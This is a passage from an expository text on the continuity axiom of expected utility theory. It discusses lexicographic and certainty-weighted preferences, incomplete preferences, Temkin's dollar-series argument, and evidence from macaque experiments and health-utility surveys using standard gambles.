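Continuity can also fail when no outcome is infinitely more important than another. *Choice under uncertainty with the best and worst in mind* (Chateauneuf, Eichberger and Grant, 2007) models people who sort events into impossible, possible and certain. Such a person values a lottery by combining its expected utility with the utilities of its best and worst possible outcomes. The extra weight on the best outcome represents optimism, and that on the worst represents pessimism.

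Suppose a respondent puts 5% of the weight on the best outcome, 10% on the worst, and the remaining 85% on expected utility. Full health has a utility of 1 and death 0. For p strictly between 0 and 1, the gamble is worth

0.05 × 1 + 0.10 × 0 + 0.85p = 0.05 + 0.85p.

At p = 1, the gamble gives full health for certain and is worth 1, but as p approaches 1, the formula approaches only 0.90. A one-in-a-billion risk of death therefore lowers the gamble's value by about 0.10, and reducing the risk further barely raises that value.

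An outcome with a utility of 0.95 therefore has no indifference probability, because every gamble that carries a risk is worth less than 0.90 and the riskless one is worth 1. This respondent refuses the gamble at every chance below 100%, so the interviewer records a ceiling answer, just as for the respondent with the lexicographic preference.

For outcomes with utilities near the middle of the scale, the search produces an incorrect number. The table uses the melanoma averages as if they were this respondent's true utilities and adds two extreme outcomes.

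| True utility | Chance of full health at which she is indifferent |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | None: she refuses every risk of death |
| 0.88 | 0.976 |
| 0.80 | 0.882 |
| 0.52 | 0.553 |
| 0.03 | None: she takes any chance of full health |

With these weights, the recorded number is too high for any utility above one third and too low for any below it. The jumps at 0 and 1 cause the missing indifference points. Probability weighting that changes gradually can also distort the recorded numbers, but it leaves an indifference point for every outcome between the best and worst.

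This respondent violates independence as well as continuity. She prefers the outcome worth 0.95 to a gamble with a 99% chance of full health, which is worth 0.89 to her. If she had only a 50% chance of receiving the option she picks, and otherwise died, the first option would be worth 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.85 × 0.475 = 0.45 and the gamble would be worth 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.495 = 0.47, so she would switch to the gamble. The respondent with the lexicographic preference would not switch, because the first option would still give her the better chance of survival.

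An interviewer could still find the 0.95 from her choices by making both options uncertain. Each option would include a 10% chance of full health and a 10% chance of death, with the remaining 80% going to the outcome in one option and to the gamble in the other. The best and worst possible results are then the same in both options, so her optimism and pessimism affect both equally, and she is indifferent when the gamble has a 95% chance of full health.

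Chateauneuf and colleagues designed the model mainly for uncertain events without stated probabilities. In their 2003 working paper, they credit Michèle Cohen with axioms for the lottery version.

### Being unable to choose

The third respondent can't choose between stable disease and the gamble when the chance of full health is anywhere between 75% and 85%. The recorded utility therefore depends on how the interviewer searches. If he stops at the first offer she can't decide on, he will record a number near 0.85 if he works down from the top and near 0.75 if he works up from the bottom. A ping-pong search could stop anywhere in the range. Over ten years of stable disease, the two ends differ by one quality-adjusted life year. A recorded utility of 0.80 looks normal, unlike a ceiling answer.

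Economists have doubted completeness from the beginning. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017), in *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions*, note that von Neumann and Morgenstern found the axiom "very dubious". Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's that doesn't assume people can compare every pair of options. In a 1964 correction, Aumann reported that one of his theorems was false as stated. One of his repairs was to assume a stronger form of the Archimedean axiom.

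Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok develop the approach of using a set of utility functions in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2002). If the undecided respondent's utilities for stable disease range from 0.75 to 0.85, all her functions rate the gamble at least as good as stable disease when the chance of the better outcome is 85% or higher.

At exactly 85%, the function at the top of the range rates the two options equal and all the others rate the gamble higher, so she strictly prefers the gamble. With any slight increase in the risk of death, the top function rates the gamble lower while the others still rate it higher, and she can no longer choose. This violates the Archimedean axiom, which requires that a strict preference survive some small enough extra risk.

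We could instead say that she prefers the gamble only above 85%. She would then satisfy the Archimedean axiom but violate the closed-set version of continuity, because she would prefer the gamble at 85.1%, 85.01% and so on, but not at 85% itself.

Dubra (2011), in *Continuity and completeness under risk*, proves that if a person's preferences satisfy any two of completeness, the Archimedean axiom and the closed-set axiom, they also satisfy the third. The result holds for preferences that are transitive, satisfy independence, and include at least one strict preference.

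A single standard gamble shows why a person whose preferences satisfy both versions of continuity can't be undecided. Let p* be the lowest chance of full health at which she finds the gamble at least as good as stable disease. The closed-set axiom guarantees that there is a lowest one. If the gamble were strictly better at p*, then by the Archimedean axiom the interviewer could add a little more risk and it would still be strictly better, so p* would not be the lowest. She must therefore be indifferent at p*. By independence, any gamble with a smaller chance of full health is worse than the one at p*, and so worse than stable disease. This means she can always choose between the gamble and stable disease, although we never assumed that she could.

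Dubra's proof covers lotteries over a finite number of outcomes. In *Continuity and completeness of strongly independent preorders*, McCarthy and Mikkola extend the result to infinite-dimensional sets of options, using a slightly stronger Archimedean condition.

A person can also be both undecided and lexicographic. McCarthy and colleagues show that preferences satisfying independence and transitivity can be represented by a combination of several lexicographic lists, even without completeness or continuity. An interviewer would then have to find many numbers for each outcome, instead of the single number needed in the standard gamble.

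### Is it unreasonable to refuse a tiny risk?

If rationality required continuity, an interviewer could treat a refusal at every chance below 100% as a mistake and ask the respondent to reconsider. The usual test case weighs a trivial gain against the risk of death, as in Fishburn's bet, which risks execution on n flips of a penny for an extra $1. Is it irrational to refuse this bet however large n is?

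*Value and Unacceptable Risk* (Arrhenius and Rabinowicz 2005) discusses the common replies. One is that a small enough risk may well be worth taking, such as one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about the chance of getting 3,322 heads in a row with Fishburn's penny. Another is that people already accept small risks of death for small conveniences, as when they cross a busy street to look for a bargain or don't bother with a seat belt.

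Arrhenius and Rabinowicz grant both points but say that they don't justify continuity. The axiom is supposed to apply to every rational person, so its defenders have to show that refusing the risk is unreasonable, not just that accepting it is reasonable or common. I think Arrhenius and Rabinowicz are right about the logic, though the street example does count against anyone who claims to refuse all such risks and then crosses the road for a bargain.

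Repetition raises a harder objection. Suppose a person who takes the bet dies only if the penny lands heads 40 times in a row, a risk of about one in 1.1 trillion. If she takes the bet a million times, she gains an extra $1 million at a total risk of death below one in a million. If she would accept that package, it seems odd to refuse each bet in it. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call this objection challenging, and answer that a single refusal can be reasonable even if a policy of refusing is not. That answer helps only people who would accept the package. Someone with a true lexicographic preference would refuse the package too, so her choices are consistent.

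In practice she never has an option as safe as the sure $1, because everything she could do, even staying at home, carries some risk of death. She considers anything else only when the risks are exactly equal, which they almost never are, so she would have to spend her life minimising the risk of death and ignore everything else she cares about.

The respondent with the jump at certainty avoids this, but her caution makes no difference when death is possible whatever she does, because the 10% weight on the worst outcome then applies to every option and cancels out. If the best possible outcome is also the same for every option, she will trade small risks for small gains exactly as expected utility theory recommends.

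Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, argues that exploitation arguments can defend every axiom of expected utility theory, including continuity. The simple money pump that exploits people with circular preferences doesn't work on the lexicographic respondent, because she never pays to return to where she started. A seller could take nearly all her money for a tiny reduction in risk, but she would have bought what she wants most. Calling her irrational for making this trade assumes that her priorities are wrong.

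### From one dollar to ruin

The philosopher Larry Temkin raised a different problem in 2001. Imagine a series of annual incomes that starts just above $1 million and falls by a dollar at a time to zero. At each step, a good enough chance of gaining a dollar seems to make up for the risk of losing one. Yet a well-off person might think no chance of an extra dollar is worth any risk of losing everything. Temkin argued that these two judgements conflict if we also accept transitivity and substitution, the principle that replacing a prize with an equally good one leaves a lottery equally good. *Unacceptable Risks and the Continuity Axiom* (Jensen 2012) presents the same conflict, in which anyone who rejects continuity in the extreme case has to give up continuity in the easy cases, substitution or transitivity.

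Arrhenius and Rabinowicz found a serious flaw in Temkin's proof. He assumed that every outcome has a real-number utility and that a lottery is worth its expected utility. Together, these assumptions already imply continuity. If three outcomes have utilities of 10, 7 and 2, a lottery with a 5/8 chance of the best and a 3/8 chance of the worst must be worth 7, the same as the middle outcome. The same calculation works for any three numbers.

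Their own proof doesn't use utilities. Suppose outcomes a, b, c and d run from best to worst, b is as good as an even chance of a or c, and c is as good as an even chance of b or d. Replacing c in the first lottery with the second lottery makes b as good as a 1/2 chance of a, a 1/4 chance of b and a 1/4 chance of d. A longer series works the same way, and some chance of the last outcome always remains. The person must then accept a risk of disaster for something at best slightly better than what she has.

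This falls short of continuity because b still appears among the prizes. The full independence axiom lets us remove the quarter chance of b from both sides, which makes b as good as a 2/3 chance of a and a 1/3 chance of d. If a person accepts even odds at every dollar step, the same reasoning implies that $1 million for certain is as good as a gamble on one extra dollar with a one-in-1,000,001 chance of ruin.

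The conclusion is less alarming for someone slightly more cautious. If she requires a 51% chance of gaining the dollar at each step, the risk of ruin she must accept is smaller than one in 10¹⁷⁰⁰⁰. She would still satisfy continuity while refusing any gamble anyone could actually offer her. Temkin's argument is therefore a problem only for people who insist on refusing every risk in principle.

### Which step to reject

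Arrhenius and Rabinowicz consider giving up transitivity a desperate measure, and examine three other ways out.

One response is to deny that small steps can lead from a good outcome to a disaster. With a lexicographic preference, some step must bring a loss on the more important dimension, and no chance of a small gain can make up for it. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz object that it is hard to find such a step in a series of incomes. They also point out that a lexicographic ranking lets the slightest difference in the chance of survival outweigh any other benefit, as in the choice between the two treatments.

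Another option is to reject substitution. In an example adapted from the economist Maurice Allais, a person considers $1,000 for certain as good as a 90% chance of $3,000. If she has only a 50% chance of receiving whichever she chooses, she may prefer the $3,000 gamble, because the $1,000 is no longer certain.

The respondent with the jump at certainty takes this position. Suppose health states run from full health to death in steps of 0.05. For any three neighbouring states, she is indifferent between the middle one and a gamble with about a 53% chance of the better one and otherwise the worse one. Yet she would not give up a certain 0.95 for a gamble between full health and death, however small the chance of death. Her preferences are transitive, and some probability makes her indifferent in every easy case but none does in the extreme one.

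Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reply that rejecting substitution isn't enough. They derive the unwelcome conclusion again from two assumptions: that continuity in easy cases extends to lotteries, and that anything as good as a slightly worse option is itself slightly worse. But this respondent has a reason to reject the first assumption. A gamble with a one-in-a-thousand risk of death is worth about 0.90 to her, only slightly below 0.95. Yet mixing it with full health never raises its value above 0.90, because the mixture still carries the risk of death she wants to rule out.

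Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prefer to reject continuity for easy cases. Somewhere in the series, incomes stop being satisfactory. A person who is sure of a satisfactory income might reasonably refuse to risk an unsatisfactory one to get a slightly higher income, however small the risk, even though the unsatisfactory income is only a dollar lower than the satisfactory one. Because the borderline is vague, nobody can say at which dollar incomes stop being satisfactory, and each step looks harmless. They compare this with the puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, but removing enough grains does.

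The comparison explains why the easy cases look so convincing, but the refusal is hard to defend once we put a number on the threshold. Suppose $30,000 is the lowest satisfactory income. A person who has it would have to turn down a 99.9999% chance of $30,001 because of a one-in-a-million chance of $29,999. Peter Vallentyne made a similar objection, which Arrhenius and Rabinowicz acknowledge: it seems irrational to attach so much importance to a label when the outcomes barely differ. They answer that people can reasonably care whether their lives are satisfactory as well as how much better one life is than another. That is more persuasive for a real threshold, such as being able to pay the rent, than for a one-dollar difference on a smooth scale of income.

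## Do people break the continuity axiom, and could an experiment show it?

No finite list of refusals can prove that someone breaks the continuity axiom. Suppose the woman with hay fever tells an interviewer that she would refuse a one-in-a-thousand risk of death in exchange for a cure, then one in a million, then one in a trillion. Continuity requires only that she accept some risk above zero, and that risk could always be smaller than the last one she refused.

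Accepting the gamble is more conclusive than refusing it. If she refuses at a 10% risk of death and accepts at 0.1%, she has satisfied the axiom for full health, hay fever and death. But the axiom covers every three outcomes or lotteries that a person can rank, so no finite number of such results can establish it in general. An experiment can show that a person satisfies continuity for three particular outcomes, but it can't show that she violates it for them.

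An experimenter can refute a claim stronger than the continuity axiom, for instance that a respondent accepts some risk of at least one in a million. Interviewers rely on such claims. The seizure study, for example, offered no risk between zero and 10%, so it could find an indifference point only for people who would accept a risk of at least 10%.

### Four macaques and some fruit juice

Ferrari-Toniolo, Bujold and colleagues (2021), in *Nonhuman Primates Satisfy Utility Maximization in Compliance with the Continuity Axiom*, concede that nobody can test for exact violations, because that would take infinitely many ever smaller steps in probability. They argue that a coarser test is still worth running because animals can't perceive very small differences in probability, so it would matter if an animal never switched its choice across the steps it can notice. This argument suits monkeys better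 than people. A person can read "one in a million" even if she could never see the difference between that and zero in a picture, so tests on people have no natural smallest step.

The researchers trained four adult male rhesus macaques to choose between two images on a screen, each of which stood for possible amounts of fruit juice and the chances of getting them. For two of the monkeys, the height of a horizontal bar showed the amount and its width showed the probability. Training took several months, and each animal made more than 10,000 choices.

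In the basic test, the choice was between a fixed amount of juice, such as 0.25 ml, and a gamble that gave either a larger amount, such as 0.5 ml, or nothing. The chance of the larger amount ranged from 10% to 90% in steps of ten percentage points. For the other two monkeys, the steps were 12.5 points and the worst outcome was a little juice instead of none.

Monkeys don't always make the same choice twice, so the researchers counted an option as preferred only if the animal chose it significantly more than half the time. To comply with the axiom, an animal had to do three things:

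- prefer the fixed amount to at least one of the gambles
- prefer at least one other gamble to the fixed amount
- choose the gamble more often as the chance of the larger amount rose.

The first two conditions are the Archimedean version of continuity, adapted to choices that vary from trial to trial. For each set of amounts, the researchers then fitted an S-shaped curve to the choices and used it to estimate the indifference probability, at which the animal would choose the gamble half the time.

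The researchers also checked the axioms the test assumes. The monkeys ranked amounts of juice transitively in all 141 combinations tested. They could decline to choose, which would violate completeness, but they rarely did. When they declined, it was with pairs of small rewards, and the researchers left those pairs out of later tests.

All four monkeys complied with the axiom for every set of amounts. Their indifference probabilities also changed sensibly. When the fixed amount rose from 0.25 to 0.35 ml, or the larger amount fell from 0.5 to 0.4 ml, the monkeys needed a better chance of the larger amount before they would gamble.

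Two of the monkeys went on to harder versions. In 14 tests the fixed option was itself a gamble, and in four others some gambles had three possible amounts. Both animals' choices satisfied the continuity axiom every time. In one series the researchers changed the larger reward by only 0.01 ml at a time, and the indifference probability shifted without a visible jump.

The monkeys always had an indifference point, but the indifference probabilities drifted over weeks. They also fell by 0.02 to 0.10 on average between the first and second halves of a session, so the monkeys accepted slightly worse odds later on. The researchers suggest that the juice the animals had already drunk may have contributed.

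These results rule out two simple lexicographic rules for these animals. A monkey that always chose the largest possible reward would have gambled even at 10%, and one that always chose the best odds would have refused even at 90%.

The test is worse at detecting a jump at certainty. The respondent with such a jump had an indifference point except for outcomes close to the best or the worst, so for most amounts of juice she would comply with the axiom, as the monkeys did.

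The results are also weak evidence about whether continuity holds for outcomes like death or catastrophe. The worst outcome for a monkey was little or no juice on one trial, with another trial to follow. Continuity looks doubtful when one outcome seems to matter without limit, and no amount of juice between 0 and 0.9 ml seems to matter that much. Even a person who puts survival before everything else would satisfy the axiom when gambling for juice.

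Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues state that nobody had tested the axiom on human subjects, and that economists accept it as a reasonable condition. They also say that all the major theories developed to replace expected utility theory, including prospect theory, need continuity, so a failure would affect those theories too. Health economists have unintentionally run something close to the missing human test, because they routinely offer people gambles in which death is a possible outcome.

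### Refusals in health surveys

Matza, Boye and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of caregiver and parenting status on time trade-off and standard gamble*, reanalysed interviews in which 80 people in London valued four descriptions of osteoarthritis of the hip. Respondents could spend ten years in the state described or take a gamble between ten years in full health and death. The interviewer changed the odds in steps of ten percentage points, so the smallest nonzero risk of death was 10%. The table shows how many of the 78 people with a recorded answer refused every risk.

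| State | People with dependants who refused (of 29) | Others who refused (of 49) | All who refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild osteoarthritis | 24 | 40 | 82% |
| Moderate osteoarthritis | 20 | 33 | 68% |
| Moderate, with an upset stomach from medication | 18 | 29 | 60% |
| Severe osteoarthritis | 9 | 9 | 23% |

Most of these respondents refused a 10% risk to be rid of mild osteoarthritis, but this doesn't violate continuity, which requires only that they accept some risk, however small. The last row suggests that few of them put survival ahead of every other concern, since anyone who did would also have refused to gamble on severe osteoarthritis, and only 18 people refused. Some of the rest might rank severe pain alongside survival and mild stiffness below both. A simpler explanation is that they would accept some risk below 10%, the smallest they were offered, to be rid of mild osteoarthritis.

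Matza and colleagues wanted to know whether people with dependants refuse more often than people without. A parent might well think no relief from hip pain is worth any risk of leaving a child alone. For mild osteoarthritis, the two groups refused at almost the same rate. For severe osteoarthritis, 31% of those with dependants refused, compared with 18% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, but one group had only 29 people, so the comparison could easily miss a real difference.

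The researchers recorded every refusal as a utility of 0.95, halfway between 1 and 0.90, the lowest utility consistent with refusing a 10% risk. This is a reasonable guess for someone whose limit is below 10%, but it has a large effect on the results. The average utility of mild osteoarthritis is about 0.91 under this rule, but it would have been about 0.95 if they had recorded refusals as 1, and 0.87 if they had recorded them as 0.90. The answers are equally consistent with any average in that range, so a cure that lasted ten years could be worth anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.3 quality-adjusted life years, compared with about 0.9 under the researchers' rule.

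Kuspinar, Pickard and Mayo (2016), in *Developing a Valuation Function for the Preference-Based Multiple Sclerosis Index*, asked 61 people with multiple sclerosis to value 12 health states online. Participants imagined living in each state for the rest of their lives, then used a drop-down menu to choose the highest risk of death they would accept from a treatment that might restore full health. The menu went up in steps of five percentage points from 0%, and anyone who refused all risk by choosing 0% got a utility of 1 for that state.

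A quarter of the participants gave a utility of 1 to severe difficulty in walking, and the same proportion did so for severe fatigue and for severely impaired concentration. Taken literally, a utility of 1 means that the state is as good as perfect health. But when the same participants rated the states on a scale from 0 to 100, none of them put any of the three at the top. The median ratings were 0.5 for walking and fatigue and 0.6 for concentration. So the refusals can't mean these people saw nothing wrong with the states.

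They could still mean several other things. Kuspinar and colleagues note that existing treatments for multiple sclerosis are rarely life-threatening, so a gamble on death is unlike the choices patients face. The questionnaire also called death "failure", which may have left some participants unsure what they were risking. Of the 61 participants, 36 found the standard gamble fairly or very difficult, compared with 21 for the rating scale. Six found the gamble very easy, but they gave practically every state the same value, 0.95, so it's hard to believe they weighed each state separately.

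Patients can give the maximum utility to their own health too. Kuspinar and colleagues cite work by Juniper and colleagues in which 23 of 40 asthma patients gave their current health a utility of 1, the maximum, in a standard gamble, although most of the 40 needed inhaled steroids.

### Risks as small as one in a million

If many people refuse because even the smallest risk on offer is more than they would accept, those refusals should disappear as the risks get smaller. *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment* (Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues, 2026) used much smaller risks. The study recruited 300 people online, with quotas for age, sex and party so that the sample resembled the UK population. It examined how people value life satisfaction and inequality, but its data also bear on continuity.

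Participants read about five imaginary lives. The person in the best one loves their job, is very happy with family and friends, and plays sport almost every day. The person in the worst is physically unable to work, struggles to pay the bills and always feels lonely. Participants typically rated the five lives at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 out of 10 for satisfaction.

The gambles were chained, so that each question offered a choice between living one life for certain and taking a gamble that could lead to the next better life or the next worse one. Only the gamble that started from the worst life carried a risk of death. The first risk was 1 in 2. Each time participants refused, they were offered a smaller risk, first 1 in 5, then 1 in 10, then 1 in 100, and then in tenfold steps down to 1 in 1,000,000. The survey illustrated each probability with a picture and compared it with something familiar,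 such as the 1 in 100 chance that a UK adult aged 20 to 49 will die within ten years.

Everyone answered two versions. In the personal version, they made a medical decision for themselves. In the societal version, they imagined being a policymaker choosing between giving everyone the same life and giving some people a better life and others a worse life or death. The policy would also affect them, but they didn't know how.

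Cooper and colleagues turned each answer into the ratio of the utility lost if the gamble goes badly to the utility gained if it goes well. If someone is indifferent when the risk is p, the ratio is (1 − p)/p. The survey showed only which of the listed risks a person accepted, so the researchers set p halfway between the last risk refused and the first accepted, on a logarithmic scale. A person who refused a risk of 1 in 10 and accepted 1 in 100 has a p of about 3.2% and a ratio of 30.6. For a person who refused even one in a million, the researchers set p to zero, which makes the ratio infinite.

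The paper doesn't report how many people refused a one-in-a-million risk. It states only that "some respondents" showed infinite risk aversion in societal gambles involving death. But the quartiles set an upper limit. In the personal gamble on death, three quarters of those who reached a decision had a ratio of 30.6 or less, so no more than about a quarter refused a 1% risk of dying. In the societal gamble, the upper quartile was 315.2, which is the ratio for someone who refused 1 in 100 and accepted 1 in 1,000. So no more than about a quarter refused 1 in 1,000, and the share who refused one in a million can't be higher.

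In the societal gamble, the median ratio was 30.6, so at least half the participants refused a risk of 1 in 10. If the survey had stopped at that risk, as the osteoarthritis interviews did, all of these people would have given ceiling answers. But at least half of them took the gamble by the time the risk had fallen to 1 in 1,000. This is good evidence that people who refuse in a survey with coarse steps often have an ordinary indifference point at a smaller risk. It also means that most participants accepted some risk of death, as continuity requires, although the choices were hypothetical.

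The infinite ratios in the societal gamble are weak evidence against continuity. In a country of 60 million people, a one-in-a-million risk means about 60 deaths. A participant could accept that risk for herself and still think a policymaker has no right to cause those deaths to improve everyone else's lives. Cooper and colleagues also warn that people who imagine themselves in public office may give the answer they think the public would approve of.

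Some participants were also extremely cautious when the gamble didn't involve death. In one gamble, a person with a good life and a job they like could take a chance on the best life, at the risk of a life with a rather dull job and weaker family ties. In the personal version, at least a quarter of participants refused a 1 in 10 risk of the duller life, and the upper quartile was the same as in the gamble on death. In the societal version, at least a quarter refused a 1 in 100 risk. A special priority for survival can't explain these refusals. They look more like the attitude Arrhenius and Rabinowicz defend, that of a person who won't risk a satisfactory life for a slightly better one.

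People who refused every risk of death also caused a problem for the calculations, because chaining gives them a utility of 1 for every life, as in the hay fever example. Cooper and colleagues therefore estimated utilities for the five lives a second time without the gambles on death. To average a person's ratios across gambles, they converted each ratio r to (r − 1)/(r + 1), which can't exceed 1. An infinite ratio becomes 1 and a ratio of 315.2 becomes 0.994, so the averages hardly distinguish someone who refuses every risk from someone who accepts a risk of 1 in 1,000.

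Unlike most surveys, this one distinguished refusal from indecision. Participants could answer "can't choose" at any point, and if they still couldn't decide at the next lower risk, the researchers marked the gamble as undecidable. About 17% of participants left at least one of the main sets of gambles incomplete. Some said they had too little information or found it hard to decide for other people, and some were uncomfortable with choices about death. Excluding the gambles on death, 90% of participants completed everything. In a survey without the "can't choose" option, some of these people would presumably have refused every risk, and the researchers would have recorded a very high utility.

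There is also a slight hint that a few people refuse on principle. Cooper and colleagues fitted models to each participant's choices, and all the models predicted that people would accept very small risks a little more often than they did. This would happen if some participants had no indifference point. It would also happen if people treated tiny probabilities as larger than they are, but models that allowed for this fitted no better overall. The evidence is thin, since only 18% of the choices involved a risk below 1%.

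### Telling the explanations apart

A ceiling answer therefore has at least four possible explanations. The respondent may put survival before everything else. She may be willing to accept some risk, but only one smaller than the smallest offered. She may value certainty for its own sake. Her answer may also not express a preference about risk, because she misunderstood the question or objected to it.

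Some researchers treat refusals mainly as a sign of the last problem. Flood, Barlow and colleagues (2018), in *What utility scores do mental health service users, healthcare professionals ...*, ran an online survey about conditions such as psychosis and severe depression. They called respondents "zero-traders" if they refused any gamble that carried a risk of death or, in another task, refused to give up any years of life for better health. They used the numbers of zero-traders and completed surveys, along with difficulty ratings, to judge whether people understood and accepted each method. The number of zero-traders can show that a method has problems, but it can't distinguish respondents who were confused from those who understood the question and meant their answer.

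Three further questions would help distinguish between the explanations. The table shows how a respondent who has refused every risk so far should answer each.

| Explanation | Smaller risks of death | The same extra risk of death in both options | A worst outcome other than death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival comes first | Still refuses | Still refuses | Gambles if the odds are good enough |
| Her limit is below the smallest risk offered | Gambles once the risk is small enough | Has the same limit as before | Gambles if the odds are good enough |
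| Certainty has a value of its own | Still refuses | Accepts larger risks than before | May still refuse if the sure outcome is close to the best |
| She objects to gambling with death | Refuses or can't choose | Refuses or can't choose | Gambles if the odds are good enough |
| She misunderstood the question | Unpredictable | Unpredictable | Unpredictable |

The middle question is the test that recovers the true utility of someone with a jump at certainty. It adds the same chances of full health and death to both options. Someone who values certainty for its own sake should then accept risks she refused before, but the change makes no difference to someone who puts survival first. The question fails if the respondent ignores the part that both options share and thinks only about the rest.

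An interviewer can catch misunderstandings by first offering a cure that carries no risk. The interviews with oesophageal cancer patients started this way, with a 100% chance of perfect health. Anyone who turns that down has either misread the question or doesn't want the cure, so her later answers shouldn't count as refusals of risk. A rating scale can serve the same purpose, as it did for the patients with multiple sclerosis, by showing whether she thinks the state is worse than full health.

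An objection to gambling with death is harder to distinguish from a preference that puts survival first, because both kinds of respondent refuse when death is possible and gamble when it isn't. The interviewer has to ask for reasons. Someone who says "I would never take that chance" is expressing a preference, while someone who says "nobody should have to choose this" is objecting to the survey. Flood and colleagues gave their respondents space to explain what had influenced their answers, and such a short comment may tell the interviewer more than another round of gambles.

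No choice can distinguish someone who puts survival first from someone whose limit is extremely small. But a limit of one in a million is already below the risks of ordinary life. By the comparison in Cooper and colleagues' survey, a UK adult aged 20 to 49 runs a one-in-a-million risk of dying about every nine hours. The interviewer could ask the respondent directly whether any risk would be small enough. A "no" would cover every probability, which no series of choices can do. But it would be only a statement about what she would do, and she might say it sincerely and still act differently.

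## Do people give the same utilities when the question, the wording or the day changes?

Suppose a respondent says that stable disease is as good as an 80% chance of full health. Her answer gives a usable utility only if she would give about the same number again. An interviewer can check this by asking a different question that should lead to the same utility if she satisfies the axioms, by asking the same question in different words, or by repeating the original question word for word a few weeks later.

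People's answers change in all three cases, but the changes mean different things. If two equivalent questions yield different utilities, the respondent may be violating an axiom. If only the wording has changed, the problem is more basic, because the axioms describe preferences between lotteries, and rewording the question doesn't change the lottery. If a few weeks have passed, the respondent might have changed her mind.

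### Changing the best or worst outcome

Chained gambles are the usual test of equivalent questions. Suppose a respondent gives a state x a utility of 0.6 in an ordinary standard gamble, with death as the worst outcome. The interviewer then asks about a milder state y and makes x the worst outcome instead of death. She is indifferent when the gamble has a 70% chance of full health and a 30% chance of x. The utility of y should therefore be

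0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88.

Now he asks about y directly, with death as the worst outcome, and she answers 0.80. Her three answers can't all fit the axioms. By independence, she can replace x in the second gamble with the 60% gamble she finds equally good, which gives an 88% chance of full health and a 12% chance of death. By transitivity, she must then find an 88% chance of full health as good as an 80% chance, but the larger chance has to be better.

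To be consistent, she should have been indifferent at a 50% chance of full health in the second gamble, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80. Her answer was 20 percentage points too high, but the final utility is only 0.08 too high, because the gamble's two outcomes, full health and x, differ in utility by only 0.4. Chained utilities can therefore look fairly consistent even when they are calculated from inconsistent answers.

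The interviewer can also replace the best outcome. If y is as good as a 90% chance of a better state z and a 10% chance of death, and z is worth 0.9, then y should be worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Health economists call this "chaining to the success outcome", and they call replacing the worst outcome "chaining to the failure outcome".

Llewellyn-Thomas, Sutherland and colleagues (1982), in *The measurement of patients' values in medicine*, asked 64 patients to value a set of health states, first with perfect health and death as the outcomes of the gamble and then with other health states in their place. Changing the outcomes significantly affected the patients' values. The researchers concluded that the standard gamble is internally inconsistent, which they considered a major limitation on its use in medicine.

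Illnesses are hard to imagine from a description, so some of the inconsistency might come from confusion about the health states. Oliver (2003), in *The internal consistency of the standard gamble*, avoided this difficulty by using years of life in good health. He interviewed 30 students and graduates recruited through the London School of Economics. In a typical question, a doctor tells the respondent that she will live 10 more years without treatment. A treatment could give her 40 years, but it could also kill her immediately. The respondent marks the smallest chance of success at which she would accept it. In pilot interviews, people had found this easier than saying when they were indifferent.

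Oliver set 40 years at 1 and immediate death at 0. The table gives the median utilities.

| Years for certain | Asked directly | With a shorter life as the best outcome | With some years of life, not death, as the worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.77 and 0.77 | not asked |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 30 | 0.98 | not asked | 0.99 and 0.99 |

Another question about 20 years replaced both outcomes, with 30 years as the best and 10 years as the worst, and gave a value of 0.94. Values were significantly higher than the direct ones in three of the four tests with a new worst outcome. The exception was the test of 30 years with 20 years as the worst outcome, where the direct value was already so close to 1 that there was little room for a higher one.

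The conversion makes the gaps in the table smaller than the differences in people's answers. Consider a respondent whose utilities equal the medians, with 10 years at 0.75 and 20 years at 0.90. She should give up a certain 20 years for a gamble between 40 years and 10 if the chance of 40 is at least 60%. A chained value of 0.96 means she demanded an 84% chance.

None of the three tests that changed only the best outcome showed a significant difference. Oliver notes that earlier health studies had also generally found consistent values when researchers changed the best outcome, and values that were often too high when they changed the worst. But in Oliver's three tests, the chained medians were still slightly above the direct ones, and 30 people are too few to rule out a small upward bias.

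*The Endowment Effect and Expected Utility* (Morrison, 1998) uses a larger interview survey, done in 1991 for Britain's Department of Transport, in which a random sample of 414 people valued three common road injuries. The average utility of the one permanent injury was 84.6 out of 100 when the worst outcome of the gamble was death. It rose to 93.9 in a chained version, where a more serious injury replaced death as the worst outcome and a second gamble supplied the value of that injury. Of the 391 people who answered both versions, 210 gave the permanent injury a higher value in the chained one, 35 gave it a lower value, and 146 gave it the same value.

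The other seven comparisons, all for temporary injuries, went the same way. Adding a third gamble to a chain of two raised one average from 96.2 to 98.0, and adding a fourth to a chain of three raised another from 98.7 to 99.3. In each of these comparisons, more than 60% of people had the same utility both times, presumably because many refused every risk and so got the maximum.

Preventing one permanent injury saves 15.4 points by the direct method but only 6.1 by the chained method, although both figures come from the same people and should be equal. A transport department could easily find a safety measure worth its cost using the first figure but not the second.

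### Changing the sure outcome instead of the odds

An interviewer can also check answers to a standard gamble with the certainty-equivalence method, which reverses the question. Suppose a person says that $100 for certain is as good as a 60% chance of $200. The interviewer then asks her what sure amount would be as good as a 60% chance of $200, and to be consistent she should say $100.

In *Probability versus certainty equivalence methods in utility measurement* (1985), Hershey and Schoemaker compared questions that ask people to name a probability with questions that ask them to name a sure amount. As Morrison describes the experiment, they gave each of four groups four pairs of questions, and used the answer to one question in each pair to set up the other. The questions covered gains and losses, and some people named the probability first while others named the sure amount first. In all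 16 cases, people tended to be more cautious when they named a probability, and the difference was statistically significant in 14.

In the $200 example, this means the person would typically name a sure amount above $100, such as $120. If $200 has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0, her first answer gives $100 a utility of 0.6. Her second answer gives $120 a utility of 0.6, so $100 must have a utility below 0.6. The standard gamble therefore yields the higher utility for $100, and Oliver cites two later studies that also found this pattern.

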